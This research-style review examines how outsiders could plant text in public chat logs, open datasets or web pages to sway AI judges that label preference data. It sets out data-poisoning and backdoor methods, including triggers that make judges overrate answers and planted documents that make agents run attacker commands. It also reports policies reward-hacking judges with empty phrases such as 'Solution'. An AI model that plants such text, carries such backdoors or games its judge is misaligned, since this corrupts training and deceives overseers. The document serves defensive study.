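# Planted Text That Manipulates the AI Judges Behind Preference Data

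## How AI judges label preference data

Preference data trains a language model to favor some answers over others. Each item, called a preference pair, holds a prompt and two answers, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Developers used to pay people to mark the pairs, but many now use a second language model, an AI judge, which works faster and costs much less. Planted text is content that somebody outside the developer publishes, such as a web page, chat log, dataset or open model, so that it will later enter the labeling pipeline, sway the judge, and change the model trained on the judge's marks.

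The use of AI feedback goes back to *Constitutional AI* (Bai et al., 2022), which trained an assistant to be harmless without human labels for harms. People wrote a short list of principles, and a language model applied them. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale et al., 2023) then compared reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with the same procedure using an AI labeler (RLAIF). The two performed about equally well on summarization, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue.

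*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) defines a judge as a function that takes the answers under review and a context containing instructions, criteria and sometimes examples. It can return a score for one answer, a preference between two, or a ranking of several. Both inputs are text, so words inside an answer can in principle affect the verdict much as the instructions do.

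### One question about vitamin D

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) takes 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. About 20,000 come from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had made public. One of these asks "what's the general consensus best time to take vitamin D supplements". Language models generated roughly another 20,000, and the rest are standard language-processing tasks and two sets of trick questions.

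To collect answers, Cui and colleagues then drew four models at random for each prompt from a pool of 17, which ranged from GPT-4 to small open models such as Pythia-12B. For the vitamin D question, they drew Falcon-40B-Instruct, GPT-4, LLaMA2-70B-Chat and UltraLM-13B. They deliberately mixed model sizes and families because, if one family's writing style always came with good answers, a model trained on the data could learn the style instead of the quality.

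GPT-4 then acted as judge. It received all four answers in a single prompt and scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. A rubric defined each score, and the judge had to give a reason for every score. On instruction following, Falcon's two-sentence answer, which suggested morning or afternoon but advised asking a professional, got a 3 because it lacked detail. GPT-4's own answer got a 4 for much the same reason. The two longest answers each got a 5. One of these, from UltraLM, recommends the morning or early afternoon because the body makes more vitamin D in sunlight at that time, which is a poor reason to take a pill then. The instruction-following score did not reflect this flaw, but truthfulness was scored separately.

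To make training pairs, Cui and colleagues averaged each answer's four scores and compared the averages. If the other three aspects also favored UltraLM's answer over Falcon's, UltraLM's became the chosen answer and Falcon's the rejected one. Four answers per prompt allow six pairs, but the finished dataset has 340,025 pairs, or about 5.3 per prompt, probably because some scores tied.

The researchers looked for 13-token runs that also occurred in three test sets and found only 48 matches, which they deleted. This filtering protects the test scores from leaked questions, but it would not catch a phrase aimed at the judge.

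To check GPT-4's labels, three annotators compared 400 pairs of answers, with ties allowed, so random guessing would agree a third of the time. GPT-4 agreed with a single annotator 59.7% of the time on average, and the annotators agreed with each other between 54.7% and 58.1% of the time. On ordinary text, GPT-4 could therefore replace a human annotator with little loss of agreement, but the test included no answers written to fool it.

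### From the pair to the trained model

Researchers use the term "policy" for the model being trained. UltraFeedback used its preference pairs to train a reward model, which was then used to train the policy. The reward model is a separate network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number. Training pushes the number for the chosen answer above the number for the rejected one, by a wider margin when the judge's scores were further apart. So the vitamin D pair trained the reward model to rate text like UltraLM's above text like Falcon's. The main version of the reward model was trained on 749,702 pairs. A little under half came from UltraFeedback, and the rest came from datasets of human preferences.

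The reward model then scored the policy's own answers. Cui and colleagues trained the policy with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement learning method in which each update makes high-scoring answers somewhat more likely while limiting how much the policy can change. They ran 80 rounds of 512 answers, about 41,000 in all. The policy's average win rate against older OpenAI models across three benchmarks rose from 52.9% to 69.7%.

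GPT-4 also judged those contests, so a quirk in its preferences could have raised the policy's score without anyone noticing. On a sample of 266 comparisons, human annotators gave the trained policy a win rate of 64.3%, and GPT-4 gave it 67.3%. The gap was small on average but wider on some benchmarks. On one of them, GPT-4 gave the policy 61.0% and people gave it 46.3%.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) doesn't use a reward model. According to *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), it trains on the pairs themselves, increasing the likelihood of the preferred answer relative to the other one while keeping the policy from drifting too far from a reference copy, usually the model as it was before this stage. Under DPO, the words of UltraLM's answer would affect the policy directly, as would any other difference between the two answers, such as a stock phrase or a formatting habit.

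### What has changed since UltraFeedback

The best-documented successor is Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues released the data, code and recipe for every stage (*Olmo 3*, 2025). For the version that answers without long reasoning, they kept much of the older design. They collected four answers per prompt, now from a pool of 22 models, and had GPT-4.1 score them with UltraFeedback's judge prompts. More than a tenth of the prompts in the preference data came from WildChat, a public log of chatbot conversations.

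Ettinger and colleagues first tried to modernize the pipeline with a better judge and a newer response pool, but the resulting data did no better than the preference data from the previous Olmo generation. They suspected that nearly all the models in the pool were now good, which left too little contrast between the chosen and rejected answers. So they required exactly two of the four answers to come from a list of seven weaker or older models, and they always paired the best answer with the worst. The average over their development benchmarks rose from 55.4 to 57.4.

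About half of the pairs now involve no judge. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) breaks the data down into 125,000 pairs from the GPT-4.1 judge, 125,000 from a rule, and 10,000 multi-turn conversations. The rule, which comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), pairs an answer from a strong model with one from a weak model and labels the strong model's answer as chosen, regardless of what either answer says. Olmo 3 used Qwen3 32B as the strong model and Qwen3 0.6B as the weak one. Text that flatters a judge cannot affect these labels, because they depend only on which model produced the answer. The rule and judge together scored 60.4 on the same benchmarks, compared with 57.6 for the rule alone, so the developers had a reason to keep the judge.

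Judges tend to favor longer answers, as the vitamin D example hints. The strong-against-weak rule does too, since bigger models write more. In a fifth of the judged pairs, the chosen answer was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one (a token is a word or a piece of one). For chat and multi-turn prompts, Ettinger and colleagues therefore kept only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 100 tokens. This removes one known bias, which they could measure because length is easy to count.

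The last stage of Olmo 3's training is reinforcement learning with GRPO (group relative policy optimization). For each prompt, the policy generates eight answers, each answer gets a score, and training reinforces the answers that beat the group's average. Programs can check mathematics, code and strict formatting instructions. For general chat, which makes up a fifth of the prompts in the reasoning models' mix, Qwen3 32B judges the answers during training. It reads each answer, writes a short explanation and gives a score from 1 to 10. On some of these prompts, it also has a reference answer to compare with. Its scores are used directly, without a reward model. Lee and colleagues had tried this approach early on, under the name direct-RLAIF, and found that it beat the version with a reward model.

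DPO on pooled answers trains on data written by other people's models, which can include planted answers. When a live judge scores answers during PPO or GRPO, the policy produces every answer itself, so the data contains prompts but no planted answers. A phrase that the judge overrates can then earn reward only if the policy already produces it occasionally. An outsider would have to make that happen earlier, for example through the pretraining data, or else work through the prompts or the judge.

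*CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) uses DPO on answers written entirely by the model in training, four per prompt, and scored by an outside model, Gemini 3.5 Flash. The developers expected the judge to prefer the two answers that came from a more verbose system prompt, but it scored the other two higher, so AI judges do not always prefer longer answers.

Apertus 1.5, an open Swiss model family released in October 2026, uses an AI judge at two training stages. According to *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026), the first stage samples 12 replies per prompt, the judge Qwen3.6-27B scores them for helpfulness, and the best and worst form a pair. The smaller, 8-billion-parameter model then goes through a second stage, which *Apertus 1.5* (2026) calls self-distillation policy optimization. The model answers a prompt, and the same judge compares the answer with a written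 charter and writes advice on following the charter more closely. A frozen copy of the model then rates the answer again with that advice in view. At this stage the judge adds whole sentences to the training signal, whereas a preference label records only which answer won.

Rubrics have also changed. UltraFeedback had one rubric for each aspect and used it for every prompt. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a more recent shift to rubric-based rewards, which extend reinforcement learning to questions without a checkable answer. In *RubricArmor* (2026), a language model drafts a separate rubric for each of 2,000 WildChat queries, and the scores under those rubrics become the GRPO reward. The query therefore affects the standard that the answer has to meet. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) adds a source document. A frozen judge scores the policy's answer using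 a rubric and a passage that the policy never sees. The passages come from a collection of roughly 100,000 scientific and technical documents.

### What an outsider can touch

An outside attacker is someone who can only publish things. They can put up web pages, upload datasets, release models and hold conversations that end up in public logs, but they cannot alter the developer's labels, the judge's instructions, the training code or the weights.

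An insider can do much more. In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) let an attacker edit the judge's rubric as long as the judge still passed its usual benchmark. The edits cut the judge's accuracy on the targeted material by up to 9.5% for helpfulness and 27.9% for harmlessness, and policies trained on the resulting labels also drifted. An outsider cannot edit the rubric but can often read it. Ettinger and colleagues printed their live judge's prompt and listed the models in their response pool, and anyone can download Qwen3 32B, so an outsider could test wording on a copy of the same judge before publishing anything.

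Outside text can enter at four places.

| Entry point | What the outsider publishes | Where the pipelines above are open or closed |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | Chat logs, prompt datasets | Open in UltraFeedback (ShareGPT) and Olmo 3 (WildChat), including Olmo 3's live-judge stage |
| The answers | An open model, or a dataset of ready-made answers | Open where a response pool supplies the answers; closed in CantoneseLLM v2 and under a live judge |
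| Pages the judge looks up | Web pages, documents | Open only if the judge consults outside material, as with the passages in *Rubric-Grounded RL* |
| The judge's own training data | Web text, open datasets | Potentially open wherever a judge learned from public text |

The first row covers more than it appears to. Switching to a live judge removes the planted answers, but developers still need prompts and continue to take many of them from public collections. The rubric-writing step in *RubricArmor* also lets a sentence in a user's query influence the criteria as well as the answer.

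The last row is the hardest for a developer to inspect, because somebody else trained the judge. A single fault there could also spread the furthest. Qwen models served as judges for both Olmo 3 and Apertus 1.5, and closed models from OpenAI and Google were judges in other pipelines. If planted text had distorted one of these models' judgment during its training, every pipeline that used it as a judge would inherit the fault, even one that used no outside prompts or answers.

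## Three views of the danger from outsiders

Research results support three views of how much harm an outsider could do. Some suggest that an outsider could succeed, because poisoning public data costs little money and a few hundred documents can be enough. Others suggest that the harm depends on access, since an outsider controls neither the labels nor the choice of data. A third set suggests that the judge's own flaws are the larger danger, because a policy can exploit them without an attacker.

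Nobody appears to have published an experiment that follows planted text from a public page, through an AI judge, into a trained policy. The evidence for all three views therefore comes from papers on related attacks, and applying their results to preference data is usually an inference beyond what the papers claim.

### The route is open

For years, papers on data poisoning assumed that the attacker could already change the training set. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, asked how an outsider could do so. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images later. When a web domain expires, whoever buys it controls what its old addresses return. In 2022 the researchers checked ten such datasets and found that $1,000 would have bought control of at least 0.02% to 0.79% of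 the images, depending on the dataset. For two of them, LAION-400M and COYO-700M, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images. Earlier poisoning experiments had often needed no more than that, though in those the attacker could also change the captions.

Their other attack used Wikipedia. Editors undo vandalism within minutes on average, so a badly timed edit rarely ends up in a training set. But Wikipedia makes the official copies that developers download by going through its articles in a documented order, so an attacker could predict to the minute when the process would reach a given page and edit it just beforehand. Editors would still undo the change on the live site, but it would stay in the copy.

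Maintainers of six of the ten datasets have since adopted the integrity checks that Carlini and colleagues recommended, which let a user confirm that a downloaded file matches the one originally indexed. The $60 figure dates from 2023, and some datasets no longer have the weakness it was based on.

An attacker may also need very little text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 documents could plant a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. This held for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), although the largest was trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. If the pattern continues, attackers will have more places to publish as training sets grow, without needing to write more.

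Comment sections are one such place. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues estimated in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) that about 0.13% of attempted comment injections would end up in a filtered web corpus. Getting 250 documents into the corpus would therefore take attempts on roughly 190,000 pages, most of which have no comment box. Automated posting could plausibly make that many attempts.

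Judges are vulnerable to the same kind of attack. In *BadJudge* (2025), Tong, Wang and colleagues tampered with a judge's training data so that it would overrate answers containing a chosen trigger.

AI judges also loosen a limit on Carlini's attacker, who could swap a picture but not its caption, because the caption was already fixed. In an AI-labeled dataset, the judge chooses the label after reading the attacker's text, so an attacker who cannot write labels may still be able to influence them. One method is deceived-label poisoning, in which the attacker plants text that makes the judge prefer an answer a careful person would not. Another is honest-label poisoning, in which the attacker puts a distinctive phrase or style, called a marker, into answers that are good on their merits. The judge is right to choose those answers, but a model trained on the labels can learn to associate the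 marker with winning.

The evidence for this last step is indirect. Carlini, Souly, Graf and their respective colleagues did not test whether a planted document reaches a judge as a prompt or an answer. Tong and colleagues came closer, pointing out that an outsider could write a very good answer containing the trigger and so anticipate its score. But they simulated this by editing the judge's training data directly, without publishing any text.

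### Access decides

The clearest argument for this view comes from people who worked on the 250-document study. Carlini also worked on it, so this is not a dispute between rival groups. Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, argued in a published summary that the result is of limited use to attackers. It says their main difficulty has always been getting any particular document they control into the training set, rather than the number of documents. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of a single web page could just make that page longer.

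Anthropic also calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker has to choose the text first, and the developer can then inspect both the dataset and the finished model. The backdoor in the study made models produce gibberish, a low-stakes behavior that is relatively easy to plant. Earlier work found it harder to make a model write vulnerable code or ignore its safety training.

Souly and colleagues are just as careful in their ethics statement, where they write that they did not demonstrate a successful end-to-end attack, because they never tested whether the backdoor would persist through realistic post-training. Post-training comes after a model has learned from web text, and consists of supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then preference training or reinforcement learning. They did find that more clean text slowly weakened one of their backdoors.

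Tong and colleagues found that the attack's success depended heavily on the attacker's access. When the attacker had full control of the judge's training data and used a rare word as the trigger, the judge gave the attacker's answers top marks 94% of the time. When the attacker could only add the word to examples that already had the top score, which is roughly what an outsider might manage, the judge gave top marks about 1% of the time. This limited attack still raised the average score from 1.3 to 2.3 out of 5, but less conspicuous triggers based on style or sentence structure did not raise it.

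Later training can also undo the effects of planted data that gets through. Graf and colleagues found that clean fine-tuning removed most of a planted preference for one brand over another, and that larger models kept proportionally less of it. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, found that clean preference training with either DPO or PPO reduced a backdoor from the fine-tuning stage to almost nothing. The backdoor returned when the attacker also swapped labels in the preference data, but an outsider cannot do that.

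The best evidence against this part of the view is *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026). The researchers pretrained models on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. The planted documents taught the models to run an attacker's command whenever a certain kind of ordinary-looking file path appeared. The researchers then applied clean supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO, following the structure of Olmo 3's recipe. After all three stages, the 4-billion-parameter model still ran the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of the test prompts. The figure was 13.1% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, so here the backdoor survived better in larger models.

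Clean DPO removed the backdoor in Sanderson and colleagues' experiment but not the one in Hu and colleagues', possibly because of what each backdoor did. Both teams trained for safety with DPO pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Sanderson and colleagues' backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, which those pairs train against directly. Hu and colleagues' made it run a shell command, which the pairs have little to do with. If this explains the difference, clean training mainly removes behavior that the clean data contradicts, and few clean datasets would contradict a preference for a harmless-looking phrase. But the two experiments differ in many other ways, so they cannot establish this.

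The quantities support the access view better. In Hu and colleagues' corpus, 0.1% is 100 million tokens, over 200 times the roughly 420,000 tokens in the 250-document attack. At a rate of 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, their attack still sometimes succeeded with the largest model. But an attack on a deployed agent can be useful even if it often fails, whereas changing a model's general preferences would require a more consistent effect.

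Hu and colleagues also write that developers usually curate post-training data privately and that this data is safe. If so, outsiders can reach preference data only through models trained on public text. This may well be true of large closed developers, but not of UltraFeedback or Olmo 3, whose developers took prompts from public chat logs.

### The judge's own flaws are the larger danger

A policy can learn to exploit a judge without outside help. Zhao, Liu and colleagues discovered this when one of their training runs collapsed (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025). The policy had stopped solving problems and was answering with only opening phrases such as "Solution", which the judge marked as correct.

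Reinforcement learning is good at finding such loopholes because it makes so many attempts. In one set of experiments in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026), the policy wrote 256 answers per step for 300 steps, and the judge scored all 76,800. Whenever an empty phrase earned a reward, training made it more common, which led to more rewards. An outsider gets no such feedback from the developer's pipeline and can at best test wording on a copy of an open judge.

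Insiders are also a worry. Ding and colleagues studied attackers who could change only the judge's rubric, and they tested some common remedies. A majority vote among three judges recovered only 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points of the lost accuracy, and in the worst setting accuracy was still down 25.7 points. A bad rubric can apparently push several judges the same way, so adding judges is weak protection.

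These findings lead to an argument against worrying about planted text. Unless an attacker has tampered with the judge's training, a planted phrase can only work on a judge that already overrates it, and the policy may well find that phrase without help. Repairing the judge would deal with both problems. Zhao and colleagues retrained a judge on empty opening sentences labeled as wrong, and its false-positive rate, meaning how often it accepted an answer that deserved no credit, fell to near zero on most of the phrases they tested. None of these researchers concludes that planted text adds little danger, since they were studying runaway training and rubric edits rather than outside attackers.

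The results of Lyu and colleagues are also the best argument against that conclusion. They predicted which flaw a policy would exploit first from the flaw's exposure, which is the judge's false-positive rate multiplied by the policy's propensity, or how often the policy produces the phrase before training against the judge. Propensity was tiny at first, with only 19 of 174,760 answers from the original policy using any of 14 known tricks. Even against the most easily fooled judge, unmodified policies exploited nothing in 300 steps. Exploitation began only in runs where the researchers had first added the tricks to the policy's fine-tuning data, at up to 4% of the examples for each trick.

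In those runs, the judge's flaws were harmless until somebody changed the training data. An outsider could have the same effect by getting similar examples into a popular fine-tuning dataset, and planted text and judge flaws would then make each other worse. It remains unclear how often a flaw stays harmless in practice, because the policy there was small, the runs were short, and Zhao and colleagues' policy needed no seeding.

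### Where the views part

The three views disagree about whether planted text reaches the judge, changes its verdict, influences the trained policy, escapes filters and inspection, and is worth an attacker's effort.

A direct test could settle much of the dispute over whether planted text reaches preference data. Researchers could add harmless, uniquely worded conversations to public chat logs and harmless answers to open datasets, then search for them in the preference data that developers release. If many attempts across several developers produced no matches, supporters of the open-route view should accept that the attack usually fails at the first step. If a fair share turned up with a judge's label attached, supporters of the access view would lose their main argument. Graf and colleagues' estimate of 0.13% cannot replace this test, because it concerns pretraining text and comes from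 simulated comments run through one open filtering pipeline.

Planted text that reaches the judge may still not change its verdict. In UltraFeedback the judge read all four answers to a prompt together, so a phrase planted in the prompt would change the label only if it helped one answer more than another. This limit does not apply to a phrase planted in a single answer. A useful experiment would test judges that developers use today on text from people who have not seen the judges' instructions. If the verdicts hardly changed, supporters of the open-route view should hold that view less firmly. Those who blame the judge's own flaws would learn most from testing a judge that has already learned to reject the empty phrases policies find for themselves. If planted text still swayed that judge, they would have to treat it as a separate danger.

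The next dispute is over how many corrupted pairs it takes to change the policy. Souly and colleagues found that the effect of poisoning depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data, but they tested pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, not preference training. When Sanderson and colleagues corrupted only the DPO pairs of a small model, their attack worked 92.8% of the time with 1.5% of the pairs supplied or altered by the attacker. In a set of 260,000 preference pairs, the size of Olmo 3's, 1.5% would be 3,900 pairs, whereas 250 pairs would be about 0.1%.

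An experiment could hold fixed the number of pairs in which planted text swayed the judge while adding clean data. If the policy changed just as much with the larger datasets, and the change survived later clean training, believers in the access view could no longer rely on clean data to dilute the planted pairs. If the effect depended only on the planted pairs' share of the data, the 250-document result would offer little evidence that an attack on preference data could work. People who blame the judge's flaws would also need to see the planted pairs produce a behavior that the same policy did not learn without them when trained for just as long against the same judge.

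Anthropic's argument that defenders have the advantage assumes that inspection finds something. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. It studies a laboratory that fine-tunes a model on instruction data that an attacker has altered to make the model favor a target such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. The poisoning could survive defenses applied to the dataset, and the defenses tested included paraphrasing the samples. The paper did not test text planted in preference pairs to sway an AI judge. A blind exercise could test this, with one team planting the text and another, told neither its wording nor its purpose, examining the data and the trained model. Repeated failure to find the text should worry anyone who relies on inspection, while routine success would weaken the open-route view.

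Even an attack that works might not be worth the effort. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues knew of no real poisoning of a web-scale dataset, and suggested that researchers had neglected how an attacker's data would get in. A skeptic could argue instead that attackers have seen little to gain. Making a model favor a stock phrase does some damage but brings the attacker no other benefit. To profit, the attacker would have to tie the phrase to something useful, such as a product recommendation or a hidden trigger, and that connection would have to survive every stage of training. A documented attack should change a skeptic's mind, as should a trial in which outsiders on a modest budget changed a model in a way they chose beforehand. Supporters of the open-route view should lower their estimate if well-funded teams, working only with what an outsider can publish, kept failing to do so.

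## Can planted text get in through public chat logs?

Public chat logs are probably the easiest place for an outsider to plant text, because anyone can type into a free chatbot and some operators publish what people type. The best-known logs come from WildChat and Chatbot Arena. WildChat offered free chatbots, built on OpenAI's models, through the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Chatbot Arena, started by the research group LMSYS and now called Arena, lets visitors ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer.

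WildChat's users agreed to let researchers collect and share their conversations. According to Suh and Chang (2026), who compare seven such collections in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, the researchers used chat histories, IP addresses and request headers to join separate records into conversations. Before publishing, they redacted personal details with automated tools and hashed the IP addresses (replaced them with codes). The first release covers April 2023 to May 2024, and the newest, WildChat-4.8M, extends the logging to July 2025. The public version of WildChat-4.8M has only about 3.2 million conversations because it leaves out those that a toxicity filter caught.

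LMSYS cleaned its logs less. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) built *LMSYS-Chat-1M* from five months of traffic on their websites, where visitors from 210,000 IP addresses talked to 25 models without registering. They tried to remove conversations containing personal information, and they tagged unsafe messages but kept them. They applied no quality filter so that the data would reflect real use. When they sorted a sample of the prompts into 20 topics, two contained many messages built on the same template, which they suspected scripts had submitted in bulk. Nobody has suggested that this was an attack, but it suggests that automated submissions can get into a published log.

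The Arena preference releases also include people's votes. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023) contained 33,000 conversations. LMArena (2025) published about 140,000 more, collected between April 17 and July 25, 2025. By then visitors could continue a conversation after voting, and the site passed the winning answer to the next two models as context. A later pair of models could therefore receive an earlier model's words as well as the visitor's. In June 2026, Arena (2026) reported over 10 million monthly users and more than 700 million conversations, far more than it has published.

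These collections are repetitive. To clean them, Suh and Chang kept only English conversations, then removed exact duplicates, opening prompts that shared a common seven-word sequence, and messages that also appeared in another collection.

| Release | Period logged | Records | English records | Left after removing repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | April–August 2023 | 1,000,000 | 766,545 | 415,087 |
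| WildChat-1M | April 2023–May 2024 | 837,989 | 473,246 | 285,771 |
| WildChat-4.8M | April 2023–July 2025 | 3,199,860 | 1,672,053 | 225,212 |
| Arena 140K | April–July 2025 | 135,634 | 60,810 | 57,184 |

WildChat-4.8M shrank steeply partly because Suh and Chang also removed its overlap with WildChat-1M. More than four-fifths of its English conversations outside that overlap were repeats of some kind. The operators had published all of this text, so repetition alone did not keep anything out of the logs. A developer who cleaned the data as Suh and Chang did would remove most planted text that used the same wording every time.

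### Who uses the prompts

Zheng and colleagues suggested reusing the prompts without the answers. Most of their conversations were with Vicuna, an early open model, and they noted that other models could write new answers. Feuer and Hegde did this in *WildChat-50M*, collecting answers to WildChat's prompts from more than 50 open models.

Olmo 3 is the clearest recent example of public chat logs being used in preference training. Ettinger and colleagues list 30,248 WildChat prompts in its DPO data and 302,406 in the data for the supervised fine-tuning stage before it. *RubricArmor* and UltraFeedback also drew prompts from public logs.

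A developer may use the prompts without anyone reading them first. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, language models picked test questions from Chatbot Arena and WildChat-1M without human involvement. That pipeline builds benchmarks, but the same kind of selection would also work for training data.

Logs can also affect training indirectly. Some developers train a "user model" on logs to play the human in practice conversations with an assistant. Suh and Chang found that a classifier could identify, well above chance, which log a user model had learned from, using only the conversations it generated. This shows that broad habits carry over from the logs. They did not test whether a rare planted phrase would also carry over.

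### One planted conversation

Suppose a visitor to a free chatbot asks how to keep cut basil fresh. The visitor adds that their gardening club, the Tuesday Sprouts, thinks good answers give temperatures in Celsius. The chatbot answers, and the service stores the exchange.

Most cleaning before the logs are released wouldn't remove the message, because nothing in it is toxic or private. The club's name is the part most at risk. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, 28.2% of conversations contain a placeholder where a name used to be, so a marker that looks like a person's name might be replaced. In the two WildChat releases, only about 1% of conversations contain privacy placeholders.

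A developer then samples prompts from the published log. If Olmo 3's 30,248 WildChat prompts had been drawn at random from the 3.2 million in the newest release, each conversation would have had just under a 1% chance of selection. At that rate, an attacker would need to plant many conversations to get a few into the data.

The developer would probably discard the chatbot's original answer and collect new ones. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes this step for an earlier model family from the institute that made Olmo 3. It adapts UltraFeedback's method, with GPT-4o as the judge, but for some prompts one of the four answers comes from the model being trained.

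At this point the judge reads the remark about Celsius, which the visitor may have typed more than a year earlier. The visitor doesn't know which models wrote the answers and can't edit them.

### Why text in a prompt often cancels out

The judge sees the same prompt with every answer, so a remark there that made it more generous to all of them would not change which one wins.

Some invented scores make this clearer. Without the remark, answer A would average 3.75 and answer B would average 4.00, so B would win. If the remark adds half a point to both, the scores become 4.25 and 4.50, and B still wins. If it adds half a point to A alone, A wins by 4.25 to 4.00. In symbols, write the judge's score for answer *y* to prompt *x* as

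s(x, y) = q(x, y) + c(x) + t(x, y)

where q is the score without the remark, c is the part of the remark's effect that is the same for every answer, and t is the part that depends on the answer. When the developer subtracts one answer's score from the other's, c disappears and t remains. (Real scores stop at 5, so a remark that pushed every answer to the top would produce a tie, and the developer would probably get no pair from that prompt.)

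The same cancellation happens inside DPO. For a chosen answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋, DPO minimizes

−log σ(β[r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋)])

Here r is the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability of writing an answer and the reference copy's, β is a constant, and σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the two r values matters. GRPO, the method in Olmo 3's last stage, also compares answers to the same prompt, so a remark that raised every score equally would not change which answers GRPO reinforces.

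This leaves two ways for a planted prompt to matter. The first is to make the judge favor a trait that only one of the answers has. Suppose the prompt contains a remark about Celsius, and two equally good answers recommend keeping basil at 18 °C (answer A) and 65 °F (answer B). The remark leads the judge to pick A. If both answers had used Celsius, or neither had, the remark would have had no effect.

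Collecting four answers instead of two makes a useful difference more likely. If each answer independently has a 10% chance of using Celsius, two answers will differ 18% of the time, but a group of four will include both kinds 34% of the time. The developer still has to pick a pair that differs in the trait, and may choose the pair based on other qualities of the answers.

In the second way, only one of the two models copies the marker. Suppose one model opens with a cheerful greeting to the Tuesday Sprouts, while the other starts with the advice about basil. If the judge picks the friendlier answer, the chosen text contains the club's name and the rejected text does not. DPO then makes the greeting more likely, along with everything else in that answer. If the judge marks the greeting down and picks the other answer, training on the pair makes the marker less likely, which is the opposite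 of the attacker's aim.

The attacker cannot control which model copies the planted text. In Olmo 3's judged pairs, two of the four answers come from weaker or older models. If these models repeat phrases from the prompt more often, the marker will tend to end up in losing answers. In the other half of Olmo 3's pairs, a rule rather than a judge always picks the stronger model's answer. There the remark about Celsius cannot change the label, but the greeting could still end up in the winning answer if the stronger model copies it.

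Both examples are also weak because the remark stays in the prompt during training, so the policy may only learn to use Celsius when somebody asks for it. That is good behavior, and the judge was arguably right to reward it. The attack works only if the policy starts to prefer Celsius, or to greet the Tuesday Sprouts, when nobody has mentioned them.

### An attacker who can also vote

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes a related experiment on whether a preference learned under one prompt carries over to others. The setting is a chatbot whose developer trains on users' upvotes and downvotes. An ordinary user can write prompts and vote, but the model writes every answer.

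In the main example, the attacker wants the model to treat an invented animal called a wag as real. The attacker asks the model to pick at random between a sentence describing the animal and one saying that no such species exists, then upvotes the reply whenever it contains the false description. The random choice matters because the attacker can upvote the false answer only if the model sometimes gives it, and a model that always gave it would have little left to learn. The false answer appeared in 43% of GPT-5's replies, about 47% of those from a small Qwen model, and 68% of those from Zephyr-7B, the model used in the main experiments.

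Hillel and colleagues then simulated the feedback instead of collecting it from a live service. They mixed 200 poisoned examples with 1,800 ordinary ones from UltraFeedback and trained Zephyr with KTO, a method that learns from single upvotes and downvotes. Tested without the random-choice prompt, the trained model chose a false statement about the animal over a true one 51% of the time, compared with 5% before training. The figure rose to 65% when the poisoned training prompts also included the question. Scores on a short general-knowledge test stayed about the same.

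Adding clean data did not dilute the attack much. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose a false financial headline 73% of the time, up from 34% before the attack. Hillel and colleagues concluded that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. Souly and colleagues had found this pattern in pretraining and fine-tuning, and the new result extends it to preference training, at least for multiple-choice questions.

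Answers to open questions were much harder to influence. When asked what a wag is, the model gave its original description in runs with up to 5,000 examples, even when 40% of the data was poisoned. With 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, it gave the false description 16% of the time. Insecure code was the exception. After training on 200 poisoned examples out of 2,000, the model left out a standard security check in 60% of its open-ended coding answers. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to strengthen something a model already does than to teach it a new fact. If so, a planted preference for Celsius would spread more easily than a greeting to an invented club.

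The results with DPO were weaker. In the same setup, the false option came up in 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of open-ended ones. The 11% is far below KTO's 51% or 65%, though Hillel and colleagues call the effects comparable. Olmo 3 uses DPO for its preference pairs, so the KTO figures probably overstate the danger to pipelines like that one.

Someone who only plants text in logs has less control than Hillel's attacker, who sees each answer before voting and can therefore make all 200 poisoned examples push the model in the same direction. With planted logs, the judge chooses the preferred answer. Suppose 100 planted prompts produce training pairs, only one of the two answers contains the marker in 50 of them, and the judge prefers the marked answer in 30 of those. The other 20 pairs teach the opposite, so the attacker has a net gain of only 10 pairs. The judge would also probably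 reject an answer that described an invented animal as real, whereas a malicious voter would not.

Arena's logs are a special case because they contain votes. A developer who trained directly on those votes would let one visitor both write the prompt and pick the winner, much as in *LLM Hypnosis*. No AI judge would be involved, though, and the visitor could vote only on what the two anonymous models wrote.

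### What nobody has tried

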